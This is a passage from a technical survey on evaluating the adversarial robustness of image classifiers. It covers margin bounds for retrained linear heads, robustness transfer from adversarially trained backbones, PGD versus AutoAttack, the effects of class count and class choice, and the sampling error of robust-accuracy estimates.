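The normalised margin is the distance in feature space from the image's feature vector to the boundary where classes $y$ and $j$ tie. An image is safe when its feature vector lies further from every such boundary than $D$, the furthest any allowed change can move it. For a given image and budget, $D$ depends only on the backbone, while the new head determines where the boundaries lie. Multiplying the head's weights and offset by ten changes neither the margin nor $D$.

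Suppose the backbone gives an image the feature vector $(3, 1)$, and allowed changes can move it by up to 1.5 in any direction. Here are two heads that both label the unaltered image correctly, with a single rival class:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| $w_y - w_j$ | (1, 0) | (3, −4) |
| $b_y - b_j$ | −1 | 0 |
| Margin | 2 | 5 |
| Length of $w_y - w_j$ | 1 | 5 |
| Normalised margin | 2 | 1 |
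| Lowest margin under attack | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Both columns use the same backbone. Head B has a larger margin than head A and looks more confident, but the attack fools only head B.

The condition guarantees safety but isn't necessary for it. If the attacker could move the feature vector only along the direction $(4, 3)$, head B's margin would not change, because $(3,-4)\cdot(4,3) = 0$. $D$ would still be 1.5 and the condition would still fail.

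On real networks, most robust images fail the condition. Nern and colleagues put a CIFAR-10 head on a backbone adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Only 13.4% of the test images met the condition, whereas 42.2% survived a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Every image that met the condition also survived. However, they also estimated $D$ with PGD, which can only underestimate the largest possible movement, so even the 13.4% isn't proven. The inequality is more useful for explaining where robustness comes from than for measuring it.

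Nern and colleagues also show that the attack can raise the average cross-entropy loss by at most $2\max_k\|w_k\|_2$ times the average $D$, and they therefore argue for penalising large weights when training the head. With such a penalty, the largest row norm in the CIFAR-10 head fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the attack raised the loss by 0.46 instead of 0.74.

The smaller bound is weaker evidence for the penalty than it looks, because halving all the weights and offsets would also halve the bound without changing any labels. The rise in loss shrank by a smaller proportion than the weights did, and the comparison doesn't include robust accuracy with the penalty. A penalty may well help by changing the direction of the weights, but these numbers aren't enough to distinguish that from a change of scale.

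### Retraining from the end of the network backwards

If robustness depends mainly on how far the features move, a robust backbone should stay useful when its head changes. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. They divided networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks each, reset the last $k$ blocks to random values, and retrained those blocks on clean images from the same dataset. They then attacked the retrained networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

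Retraining only the last block or two on clean images, while the earlier layers kept their adversarially trained weights, left robust accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. Retraining more blocks made it drop suddenly.

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) adversarially retrained selected layers of standard networks. Retraining the early layers made the networks more robust, but retraining only the late layers failed to make them robust. On ImageNet the middle layers mattered as well, so which layers matter varies with the network and dataset, but retraining the final layer alone was never enough.

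Shafahi and colleagues then trained linear heads on the frozen backbones, using clean images from new datasets. All figures are percentages, and "attacked" means accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Backbone from | New task | Budget | Standard backbone, clean | Standard, attacked | Robust backbone, clean | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.1 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 17.7 |
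| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 41.6 | 11.6 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.8 | 0.1 | 68.9 | 15.2 |

Some robustness transferred from the robust backbones without any adversarial training on the new task. The transferred heads had between two fifths and half as much robustness as networks adversarially trained on the new task, which reached 45.8% and 22.8% at 8/255, and 53.1% and 29.5% at 5/255.

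A more complex head doesn't make a standard backbone robust. One standard backbone with five hidden layers in its head appeared to reach 6.61% accuracy under PGD, but only because the loss had saturated. An attack with a margin-based loss reduced the accuracy to zero.

The backbone also has to resist strong attacks before the final layer is retrained. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) used a CIFAR-100 backbone trained only against FGSM. With a new final layer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 23.5% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

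### The early results under stronger attacks

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, obtained much higher figures when retraining only the final layer. They adversarially trained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and then adversarially trained a new final layer. At 8/255, the network reached 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the 45.8% and 24.3% of networks adversarially trained from scratch. Updating all the weights gave 57.4% and 33.5%.

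Adversarial head training may not explain the difference between 46.6% and the 17.7% that Shafahi and colleagues measured at the same budget. The backbones also differed in architecture and pretraining data, and nobody varied one factor at a time.

Both studies predate AutoAttack and relied on attacks of about 20 steps. Hendrycks and colleagues report one tougher test, which an outside researcher ran on the CIFAR-10 network that had all its weights updated in retraining. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but adding 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. The test didn't include the head-only networks.

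Newer results suggest that head-only figures suffer more than others when the attack gets stronger. Hua and colleagues adversarially trained a Swin transformer on several new tasks, starting from a robust ImageNet backbone, and tested it with both 10-step PGD and AutoAttack. These are their robust accuracies at 8/255, in per cent:

| Dataset | Head only, PGD | Head only, AutoAttack | All weights, PGD | All weights, AutoAttack |
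|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.3 | 26.6 | 59.1 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.5 | 18.4 | 35.6 | 31.8 |
| Stanford Dogs | 45.5 | 30.9 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of the head-only networks by 7 to 15 points, and that of the others by only 4 to 5. The head-only networks lost nearly a third of their apparent robustness. If the 46.6% from 2019 shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 33%. That estimate is a guess based on a different architecture and a shorter PGD attack, but it is a reason to read the 2019 figure cautiously.

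Switching from PGD to AutoAttack, a stronger attack, can change which training method looks best. On Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of dog breeds, Hua and colleagues compared six ways of adapting the network, each with a randomly initialised head. Head-only training ranked first under PGD and fifth under AutoAttack at the same budget.

Zhao and Bagchi found a similar reversal on the same dataset at 4/255. The head-only network led four methods under PGD with 69.0% accuracy, but under AutoAttack it had 52.8%, behind two methods with about 57%. Head-only accuracies from a short PGD run, and rankings based on them, are therefore likely to be unreliable.

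### Clean or adversarial images for the head

The choice of training images for the head matters most in self-supervised learning, where the backbone learns from unlabelled images and has no classifier, so its developers have to train a head before they can report robust accuracy. Researchers in this area use both protocols, which they usually call standard linear fine-tuning (training the head on clean images) and adversarial linear fine-tuning (training it on adversarial images).

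A head trained on clean images shows how much robustness survives when training does nothing to preserve it. Clean training fits boundaries that separate the unaltered feature vectors, even if an attacker can easily push features across them. Adversarial training fits the head to the feature vectors that the attack produces, so the head can give less weight to directions in which the features move easily. The result is closer to the most robust linear classifier that the backbone allows. The two protocols can rank backbones differently, and scores from one aren't comparable with scores from the other.

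The evidence on how much adversarial training of the head matters comes from backbones pretrained with labels. For a robust Swin backbone on Caltech256, Hua and colleagues attribute only 13% of the head-only network's final robustness to this training. The final robustness was 54.5%, so a head trained without adversarial examples must have reached about 47%. The backbone supplied most of the robustness, but a difference of seven points is enough to reorder a list of similar models.

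With standard backbones, robust accuracy stayed below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 after adversarial head training, even with CLIP, which was pretrained on a much larger collection of images and captions. This is expected from the inequality, because no linear boundary is safe if allowed changes to an image can move its features much further than the distance between classes, and in nearly every useful direction.

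The initial head can also affect the backbone if the researcher later updates all the weights. A random head produces large errors at first, and correcting them can disturb the backbone's robust features. Hua and colleagues therefore trained the head adversarially before adversarially fine-tuning the whole network. Averaged over five datasets, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% with a random initial head to 57.0%. On Caltech256, accuracy under PGD was 49.1% starting from a random head, 52.9% from a head trained on clean images, and 55.4% from an adversarially trained head, so clean training gave most of the benefit.

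The largest gain over a random start was on Stanford Dogs. The fully fine-tuned network there has exactly the same clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy as the head-only network it started from. Fine-tuning seems to have changed almost nothing, so the gain comes from avoiding the damage that fine-tuning does from a random start.

An adversarial head doesn't necessarily need an expensive attack during training. Zhao and Bagchi trained heads on the robust Swin backbone with seven-step PGD and with FGSM, and tested all of them with 10-step PGD at 8/255:

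| Dataset | Clean, PGD-trained head | Clean, FGSM-trained head | Robust, PGD-trained head | Robust, FGSM-trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.8% | 86.7% | 53.4% | 52.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.0% | 89.1% | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| Flowers102 | 80.7% | 80.5% | 41.6% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 87.3% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 68.8% | 24.8% | 23.4% |

The heads trained with FGSM lost between one and three points, but training one on Caltech256 took 140 minutes instead of 719. At 4/255, the drop was below one point on every dataset. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the two kinds of head scored about the same, with 26.3% and 25.2% on Stanford Dogs and 32.8% and 33.0% on Flowers102, using 1,000 images each.

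Training a whole network from scratch with FGSM often leaves it with almost no resistance to PGD, but Zhao and Bagchi did not see this collapse when they trained only the head, even with perturbations of 32/255. They suggest that the frozen features leave the network too little freedom to collapse this way.

### What one trained head shows about a backbone

If the head-only score stays high under a strong attack, the backbone's features allow a robust linear classifier for that task, because the researcher has found one. A low score shows only that this particular head isn't robust. Another linear head on the same features might do better, as head A did in the example above. Near-zero scores from several adversarially trained heads would make that unlikely, but a moderate score doesn't rule it out.

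Neither score measures the robustness of the backbone itself, and neither does $D$. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten would leave the classifier's behaviour unchanged but make $D$ ten times as large, so the raw distances of two unrelated backbones aren't comparable.

Rescaling a backbone's features also changes the effect of regularisation, a penalty on the size of the head's weights. A backbone with larger features can produce the same logits with smaller weights, which incur a smaller penalty. Using the same penalty setting for every backbone therefore regularises some heads much more strongly than others. It would be fairer to tune the penalty for each backbone on validation images, by a rule fixed in advance.

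Stopping time has a similar effect. Without a weight penalty, a head that can classify every training image correctly has no optimal weights, because larger logits always lower the cross-entropy. The scale and direction of the weights therefore depend on when the researcher stops training. Hua and colleagues chose the stopping point on validation images. Zhao and Bagchi report the highest robust accuracy on the test images at any point in training, which can inflate the result through chance fluctuations, but the bias is probably small because their head-only curves were stable.

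The random seed determines the head's initial weights and the order of the training images. For a linear head on frozen features, cross-entropy with a weight penalty is convex and has exactly one minimum, so every seed leads to the same head if training converges. This also holds for adversarial head training with a perfect attack, since the maximum of convex functions is convex. In practice, different seeds can give different heads because researchers train for a limited number of passes, often with little weight penalty, and adversarial training always uses an imperfect attack.

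Hua and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment as Zhao and Bagchi. Both groups used seven-step PGD at 8/255 to adversarially train heads on Swin transformers of the same size, which had been adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. Their robust accuracies under 10-step PGD agree to within about two points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech256, but on Stanford Dogs one group measured 45.5% and the other 34.2%. The cause of this gap isn't clear, because the groups used different optimisers and perhaps different pretrained weights.

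Most comparisons still train one head per backbone and task and report a single figure, with no spread over seeds. If one backbone leads another by two points, the difference may come from the head rather than the backbone. Training several heads on each backbone would help show which, and the extra training takes very little time when it uses clean images and stored features.

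## How the number and choice of classes change the result

Researchers who give a classifier a new head usually also use fewer classes. Keeping ten of ImageNet's thousand makes the head faster to train and shrinks the validation set from 50,000 photographs to 500. It also leaves the attacker nine wrong labels to aim for instead of 999, which can raise the measured robust accuracy without changing the backbone. The size of the increase depends on which classes remain and whether the researcher retrains the head.

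### Removing classes without retraining

The simplest case is a researcher who keeps the original head and ignores the logits of the removed classes. Let $S$ be the set of classes kept. The smaller classifier then gives the label

$$\text{label}_S(x) = \arg\max_{k \in S} z_k(x).$$

Take an image whose true class $y$ is in $S$, and suppose the image is robust in the thousand-class task. Then for every allowed change $\delta$,

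$$z_y(x+\delta) > z_k(x+\delta) \quad \text{for every } k \neq y.$$

These 999 inequalities include the nine for the other classes in $S$, so the ten-class classifier also gets $x+\delta$ right, and the image is robust in the ten-class task too. Removing classes therefore never lowers the true robust accuracy on the same images.

The comparison is only valid on the same images. A published ImageNet figure averages over photographs from all thousand classes, and a classifier can easily score below that average on ten difficult classes, even when it chooses among only those ten.

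The same argument applies to merging classes into groups if the classifier picks the class with the highest logit and reports its group, because any answer in the wrong group is also the wrong class. The argument fails if the classifier sums the probabilities within each group. For example, if the true class has probability 0.4 and two classes in another group have 0.3 each, picking the most probable class gives the right group, but summing gives the wrong one, by 0.6 to 0.4.

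Removing classes can raise the attack success rate even when robust accuracy improves, because clean accuracy can also rise and the newly correct images may be easy to attack. Suppose the thousand-class classifier labels 70 of 100 images correctly and 42 of them stay correct under attack, while the ten-class version labels 95 correctly and 50 stay correct. Robust accuracy rises from 42% to 50%, but the attack success rate also rises, from 40% (28 of 70) to 47% (45 of 95).

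The proof relies on both classifiers having the same logits, so it no longer applies once the researcher trains a new head. The original head had to separate an English springer spaniel from more than a hundred other dog breeds, while a new one might only have to separate it from classes such as churches and chain saws. If trained on clean images, the new head could rely on features such as colour or texture, which separate those classes well in unaltered photographs but may be easy for an attacker to shift. It would then be less robust than the old head on the same images. It could also be more robust, because a head trained on ten classes can place its boundaries further from all of them than a head trained on a thousand could. The researcher can only find out which by attacking the new head.

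### How many reachable classes remain

For one image, call a wrong class reachable if some allowed change makes its logit at least as high as that of the true class. An image is robust if it has no reachable class. Suppose it has $r$ of them among the 999 wrong classes, and the researcher keeps the true class and nine others chosen at random. The chance that at least one reachable class remains is

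$$1 - \binom{999-r}{9} \Big/ \binom{999}{9}.$$

| Reachable classes out of 999 | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 300 | 96% |
| 500 | 99.8% |

When a task uses a subset of the classes and keeps the original head, a vulnerable image stays vulnerable only if the subset includes a class the attack can reach. For a model with 50% robust accuracy on the thousand-class task, expected robust accuracy on a random ten-class task is about 96% if each vulnerable image has ten reachable classes, 69% if each has 100, and 52% if each has 300.

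This can also change how models rank. Suppose model A has 50% robust accuracy and ten reachable classes per vulnerable image, while model B has 55% and 300. B leads by five points on the thousand-class task, but on random ten-class tasks A leads by 96% to 57% on average. With real models, the number of reachable classes varies between images, so a reversal this large is unlikely, but two models with similar scores could swap ranks for the same reason.

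Class count matters much less for standard models at ordinary budgets. An attacker can push most images into nearly any class, so nine random wrong classes will almost certainly include a reachable one, and robust accuracy stays near zero. It did so with both ten and a hundred classes for the heads that Shafahi and colleagues trained on a standard backbone. For such models, the size of the smallest change that causes an error is more informative, because it can grow as classes are removed even while robust accuracy at 4/255 stays at zero.

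The percentages in the table are averages over random draws of the nine classes, and the result from a single draw can be far from the average. Photographs of the same class tend to have similar reachable classes, so if a draw leaves out the near neighbours of one class, many images of that class become robust at once. This is a reason to average over several class subsets.

### A theoretical limit that depends on the number of classes

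Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved an upper limit on the robustness of every possible classifier, and the limit falls as the number of classes grows. They assume that images come from a generator $g$, which turns a random vector $z$ into an image. The entries of $z$ are independent standard normal variables. The generator must be smooth, meaning that nearby vectors give similar images:

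$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le \omega\big(\|z-z'\|_2\big),$$

where $\omega$ is an increasing function. The version considered here also assumes that the classifier gives each of its $K$ labels to an equal share of the images. An image's robustness is its distance from the nearest generated image with a different predicted label, whether or not the original label was right.

Under these assumptions, the share of images with robustness of at most $\eta$ is at least

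$$1 - K\Big[1 - \Phi\big(a_K + \omega^{-1}(\eta)\big)\Big], \qquad a_K = \Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof starts from the space of random vectors, where the vectors for each label form a region with probability $1/K$, so the set outside that region has probability $1 - 1/K$. Extending the outside set by a distance $t$ in every direction adds the vectors inside the region that lie within $t$ of another label. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the added probability is smallest when the boundary is flat, in which case the outside set grows to a probability of exactly $\Phi(a_K + t)$. The added probability is therefore at least $\Phi(a_K + t) - (1 - 1/K)$, whatever the shape of the regions. Setting $t = \omega^{-1}(\eta)$ makes the corresponding images differ by at most $\eta$, and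 summing over the $K$ regions gives the bound.

In the simplest case, where $\omega(t) = t$, the bound puts at least half of all images within these distances of another label:

| Number of classes | Distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 |

For comparison, a typical random vector with 100 entries has a length of about 10. Fawzi and colleagues also note that the limit falls slowly as the number of classes grows, roughly with the logarithm of that number. Cutting the number of classes from a thousand to ten raises the limit by a factor of only 1.8.

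Existing networks are far below this limit. Fawzi and colleagues estimated that for a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm must be enough to change the classifier's label. For an adversarially trained network, they measured a corresponding distance of 0.83%, about twelve times smaller. A real network could therefore become more or less robust as classes are added, and the theorem doesn't predict which. The theorem also compares ways of dividing the same images into classes, which corresponds to merging classes rather than dropping them, since dropping a class also removes its images.

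### Experiments that vary the number of classes

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) merged classes, so all their networks trained on the same images. They adversarially trained ResNet-18-type networks on CIFAR-10 and changed only the labels. The simplest network had two labels, one for a chosen class and one for everything else. The next gave a second class its own label, and so on up to ten labels. The researchers tested every network on whether an image belonged to the chosen class, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed whether the network assigned the image to that class. They repeated this for 20 random orders of the classes.

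Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference to robust accuracy under PGD, but reducing it to four or two made the networks considerably more robust. Having fewer wrong labels to aim for can't explain this gain, because the same definition of an error applied to every network. The coarser labels must have changed what the networks learned. This effect is separate from that of removing reachable classes, and it arises only with retraining. It may be weaker when only the head is retrained, since the features can't adapt to the new labels.

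High accuracy at separating one class from everything else can be misleading. With ten equally common classes, a network that always answered "everything else" would be right 90% of the time, however strong the attack. The advantage of the two-label networks shrank when Qian and colleagues combined ten of them into one ten-class classifier. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the combined classifier had 44.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.2% for an ordinary ten-class ResNet-18.

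Other researchers have added classes together with their images, so the training set grew along with the number of classes, which makes the results harder to interpret. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained standard networks on the first few classes of MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, then added the remaining classes in order. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly afterwards generally fell as the number of classes grew, though not always.

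But each added class also brought more training images, so some of the decline that Sun and colleagues attribute to the number of classes may come from the extra data. When they kept all the classes and varied only the amount of training data, the share of images that survived the attack fell at first and rose again only with very large amounts of data. Differences in clean accuracy can also affect their measure, which is one minus the attack success rate.

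In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) controlled for the total amount of data by training two series of MNIST networks. One series used all available images of the chosen digits, and the other used exactly 10,000 images, divided equally among the digits. Robustness fell in both series as the number of digits rose from two to ten. A growing training set therefore cannot fully explain the drop, although the number of images per digit in the second series fell from 5,000 to 1,000.

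Li and colleagues used only FGSM, which they call a weak attack and chose partly because a strong one might have hidden the differences. They also added the digits in numerical order, so the two-class task was always 0 against 1, which look very different, and 9 came last, after 4 and 7, which look similar to it. With only one order, we can't separate the effect of the number of digits from the effect of which digits they were. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by using 20 random orders.

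*From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) compared whole datasets with different numbers of classes: ImageNet (1,000), CIFAR-100 (100) and CIFAR-10 (10). It ran three attacks that don't use gradients on twelve standard networks, with 1,000 images per dataset, and measured how much each attack had to distort an image to succeed. SimBA needed more distortion on the two CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet, as expected if fewer classes make a network harder to fool, but HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack needed less.

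The number of classes alone can't explain both results. ImageNet images in this comparison have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR images, and the training data and the networks' weights also differ between datasets. Juraev and colleagues suggest that image size contributed to the results for HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. The attacks also had limited running time, so they may have come closer to the smallest possible distortion on one dataset than on another.

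None of these experiments trained new heads on a frozen ImageNet backbone. Qian and colleagues provide the best evidence that the number of labels itself affects robustness, but they studied networks trained from scratch on small images. The other experiments found effects in the same direction, except with two of the attacks in the 2024 comparison, but they can't show how large the effect is.

### Which classes the researcher keeps

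Some classes are much easier to attack than others, so two ten-class tasks can differ more from each other than either does from the full task. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) measured the robust accuracy of each CIFAR-10 class separately. *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran and colleagues, 2024) did the same with AutoAttack. Both sets of figures below are for networks adversarially trained on all ten classes.

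| Class | Tian and colleagues, PGD | Losch and colleagues, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6% | 85% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 81% |
| Airplane | 63.8% | 77% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 81% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 79% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 77% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 53% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 53% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 60% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 41% |

The figures in the two columns aren't comparable, because the networks and the norms differ. AutoAttack's figures are higher even though it is the stronger attack. But in both columns automobiles are at the top and cats are at the bottom, about 45 points apart. Tian and colleagues tested four training methods against five attacks and found the same two classes at the extremes every time. Stronger white-box attacks tended to widen the gap, because most of the additional errors were in the weaker classes.

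In the first column, the four kinds of vehicle average 66% and the six kinds of animal 43%. A researcher who tested only the vehicle images would report a robust accuracy 23 points higher than one who tested only the animals, even with the same network choosing among all ten labels. On ImageNet, Tian and colleagues sampled twelve classes at random and found a gap of up to 80 points between them. With only 50 validation images per class, a single class's figure can easily be off by several points, but chance alone doesn't produce a gap of 80.

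A class can be more vulnerable because the dataset contains similar classes. Tian and colleagues found that an attack made one of their networks classify 200 cat images as dogs. When they removed all the dogs from the training set and retrained the network, 119 of those images became robust. The other 81 could still be misclassified as another class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of cats, so these 119 images would add about 12 points to the robust accuracy for cats if no other cat images changed. Retraining could have changed other images too, so the true effect of removing dogs may have been larger or smaller.

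### Errors into similar classes

Many ImageNet classes are at least as similar to each other as cats and dogs are. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong labels adversarial examples receive. They took 19,025 validation images that seven networks all classified correctly, altered them to attack one network, and recorded the wrong label whenever an altered image fooled another network. In 71.1% of the 289,244 successful transfers, the wrong label had been among the second network's five highest-ranked classes for the unaltered image.

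The wrong label was often closely related to the right one. The last column below gives the share of errors that would stay within the group if they were spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes.

| Group | ImageNet classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | With evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
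| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

These percentages come from transfer attacks, and one of the two methods used a budget of 38/255, more than nine times the usual 4/255. The attacks also stopped once an image became adversarial, which favours the nearest wrong classes. A white-box attack on a single network might produce a different distribution of errors. The percentages also count only the classes where images landed, and an image that landed on one dog breed may have had many other reachable classes. Removing the other canine classes therefore wouldn't necessarily make 84.6% of the vulnerable dog images robust.

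Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one dog breed for another should count as a successful attack. The answer depends on what the classifier is for. In an app that identifies breeds, this mistake is a complete failure, but in a camera that detects animals on a road it may not matter. Researchers can report robust accuracy for both the exact class and the broader group without retraining the classifier, but they need to run the attack again with only labels outside the group as targets. Otherwise, the attack may stop at the first wrong breed, before showing whether the dog could be misclassified as a cat.

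### Merged groups and distinct classes

Two popular reduced versions of ImageNet handle similar classes differently. Restricted ImageNet merges about 200 of the original classes into nine groups: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. ImageNette keeps ten individual classes that are easy to tell apart: tench (a fish), English springer spaniel, cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute.

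Neither Restricted ImageNet nor ImageNette counts confusions between dog breeds as errors. Restricted ImageNet gives all the breeds one label, and its test images still include every breed in the group. ImageNette includes only one breed, a spaniel. Results on Restricted ImageNet therefore cover a much wider range of photographs, but all its classes are animals, and a dog may still be close to a cat or a primate. On ImageNette, an attacker has to make the classifier mistake the spaniel for a fish or one of eight very different objects.

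Robust accuracy may be higher on ImageNette than on Restricted ImageNet for that reason, but the class-removal proof doesn't establish this, even with the original head. The proof applies only when one set of rival classes contains the other. A spaniel's rivals in ImageNette are a tench and eight objects, none of which is in Restricted ImageNet, whose fish group leaves out the tench.

The groups in Restricted ImageNet are also very unequal in size, and dog breeds make up more than half of the ImageNet classes it includes. If the test images keep those proportions, a classifier that labels every image "dog" has more than 50% robust accuracy against any attack. Giving each of the nine groups equal weight in the average reduces that classifier's score to about 11%.

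A random ten-class subset of ImageNet that includes any of the 130 canine classes has about a 51% chance of including at least two. ImageNette has exactly one, and its other nine classes are just as easy to tell apart, so it isn't representative of random subsets of the same size. Its companion dataset, Imagewoof, is unrepresentative in the opposite way, because it consists of ten dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. For some experiments, Losch and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes that keep much of ImageNet's variety but leave out closely similar classes, such as fine-grained dog types. Robust accuracy on those 200 classes can't substitute for robust accuracy on the full thousand either, because the omitted classes are often the ones an attacker can reach with the smallest change to the image.

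Li and colleagues tested the effect of how distinct the classes are, keeping the number of classes fixed. They trained the same type of network on three datasets, each with eleven classes and 1,000 training images per class. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same scenes, so images of different classes could be more alike than images of the same class. The second had eleven ordinary ImageNet classes. In the third, each class was random noise in its own brightness range, which makes the classes trivial to separate.

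Robustness under FGSM was lowest for the editing styles, higher for ImageNet photographs, and highest for the brightness ranges. The editing-style and brightness datasets are deliberately extreme, the attack was weak, and each class had only 50 test images. Even so, all three datasets had the same number of classes, so the number of classes can't explain the differences.

### How the number of classes affects the attack

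The number of classes also changes how thoroughly AutoAttack searches. By default, its two targeted attacks target the nine highest-ranked wrong classes, which covers every wrong class in a ten-class task but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting all 999 with Auto-PGD would take about 200,000 passes through the network per image instead of 1,800.

Skipping the other 990 classes probably makes little difference for most images, because the highest-ranked wrong classes are usually the easiest to reach. The 71.1% that Ozbulak and colleagues report covers only the top four wrong classes. Square Attack and Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss can also end at any wrong label, so AutoAttack misses a vulnerable image only if both of these fail and the two targeted attacks fail against all nine of their targets. This is more likely with a thousand classes than with ten, so the measured robust accuracy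 may be further above the true value on the larger task.

Measured robust accuracy can fall when a researcher removes classes from the original head, even though true robust accuracy can only rise or stay the same. A fall on the same images proves that the thousand-class attack missed some adversarial examples. The researcher can correct the error by running the ten-class adversarial images through the thousand-class classifier. It will misclassify all of them, because a wrong class that has a higher logit than the true class among the ten still has a higher logit among the thousand.

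Very small tasks cause a different problem. The ordinary DLR loss needs at least three classes, and Croce and Hein's targeted version needs four. For a target class $t$, the targeted version is

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

A two-class task, such as cats against dogs, has no third or fourth logit, so the researcher can use the margin loss instead, after checking that the logits are on a reasonable scale. AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes by default, so the researcher has to lower that number for a task with fewer than ten classes.

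Easily separated classes also make the cross-entropy gradient more likely to vanish, because the logits can keep growing once a head classifies every training image correctly. A head is much more likely to do so with ten classes as different as a church and a golf ball than with a thousand classes that include over a hundred dog breeds. An evaluation on ImageNette that relies on ordinary PGD should therefore include a second run with the logits divided by ten or a hundred.

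## How the choice of test images changes the result

Researchers usually don't have time to attack every test image. Attacking 1,000 random ImageNet images instead of all 50,000 adds sampling error, and a simple formula predicts its typical size. Choosing images because the models already classify them correctly, or because they look suitable, changes what the result measures, and a larger sample doesn't correct that.

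### The sampling error of robust accuracy

Suppose that under a fixed attack a model still classifies a share $p$ of some very large collection of photographs correctly. A researcher who attacks a random sample of $n$ of them gets an estimate of $p$ with standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and about 95% of such samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. The interval is widest at $p = 50\%$. At 10% or 90% it is only 60% as wide.

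| Images | 95% interval near 50% | Difference between two models that a test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | 28 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 | 20 |
| 512 | ±4.3 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 6.3 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | 2.8 |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 | 0.9 |

The last column applies to two models tested on separate samples. It gives the true difference that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time, which is $2.8\sqrt{0.5/n}$ when both accuracies are near 50%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 prompts per task and reports the same 28-point difference for that sample size. An ImageNet class also has only 50 validation images, so robust accuracy for a single class is about as uncertain.

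The formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero when a model classifies no image correctly under attack, as often happens with standard models. A model with a true robust accuracy of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of getting all of 1,000 random images wrong. A score of zero out of 1,000 therefore shows only that robust accuracy is probably below 0.3%.

The interval also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines robust accuracy relative to a particular finite set of images. If that set is the ImageNet validation set, a sample of 5,000 covers a tenth of it, which shrinks the interval from 1.4 points to 1.3. Estimating robust accuracy on new photographs of the same kind requires the full 1.4-point interval, and even testing on the complete validation set leaves an uncertainty of 0.4 points.

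The confidence interval assumes that the test images are a random sample. If the image files are sorted by class, the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images cover only 20 classes. The interval also doesn't include error from the attack. If a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy by ten points, testing on all 50,000 images won't remove that error.

### Comparing models on the same images

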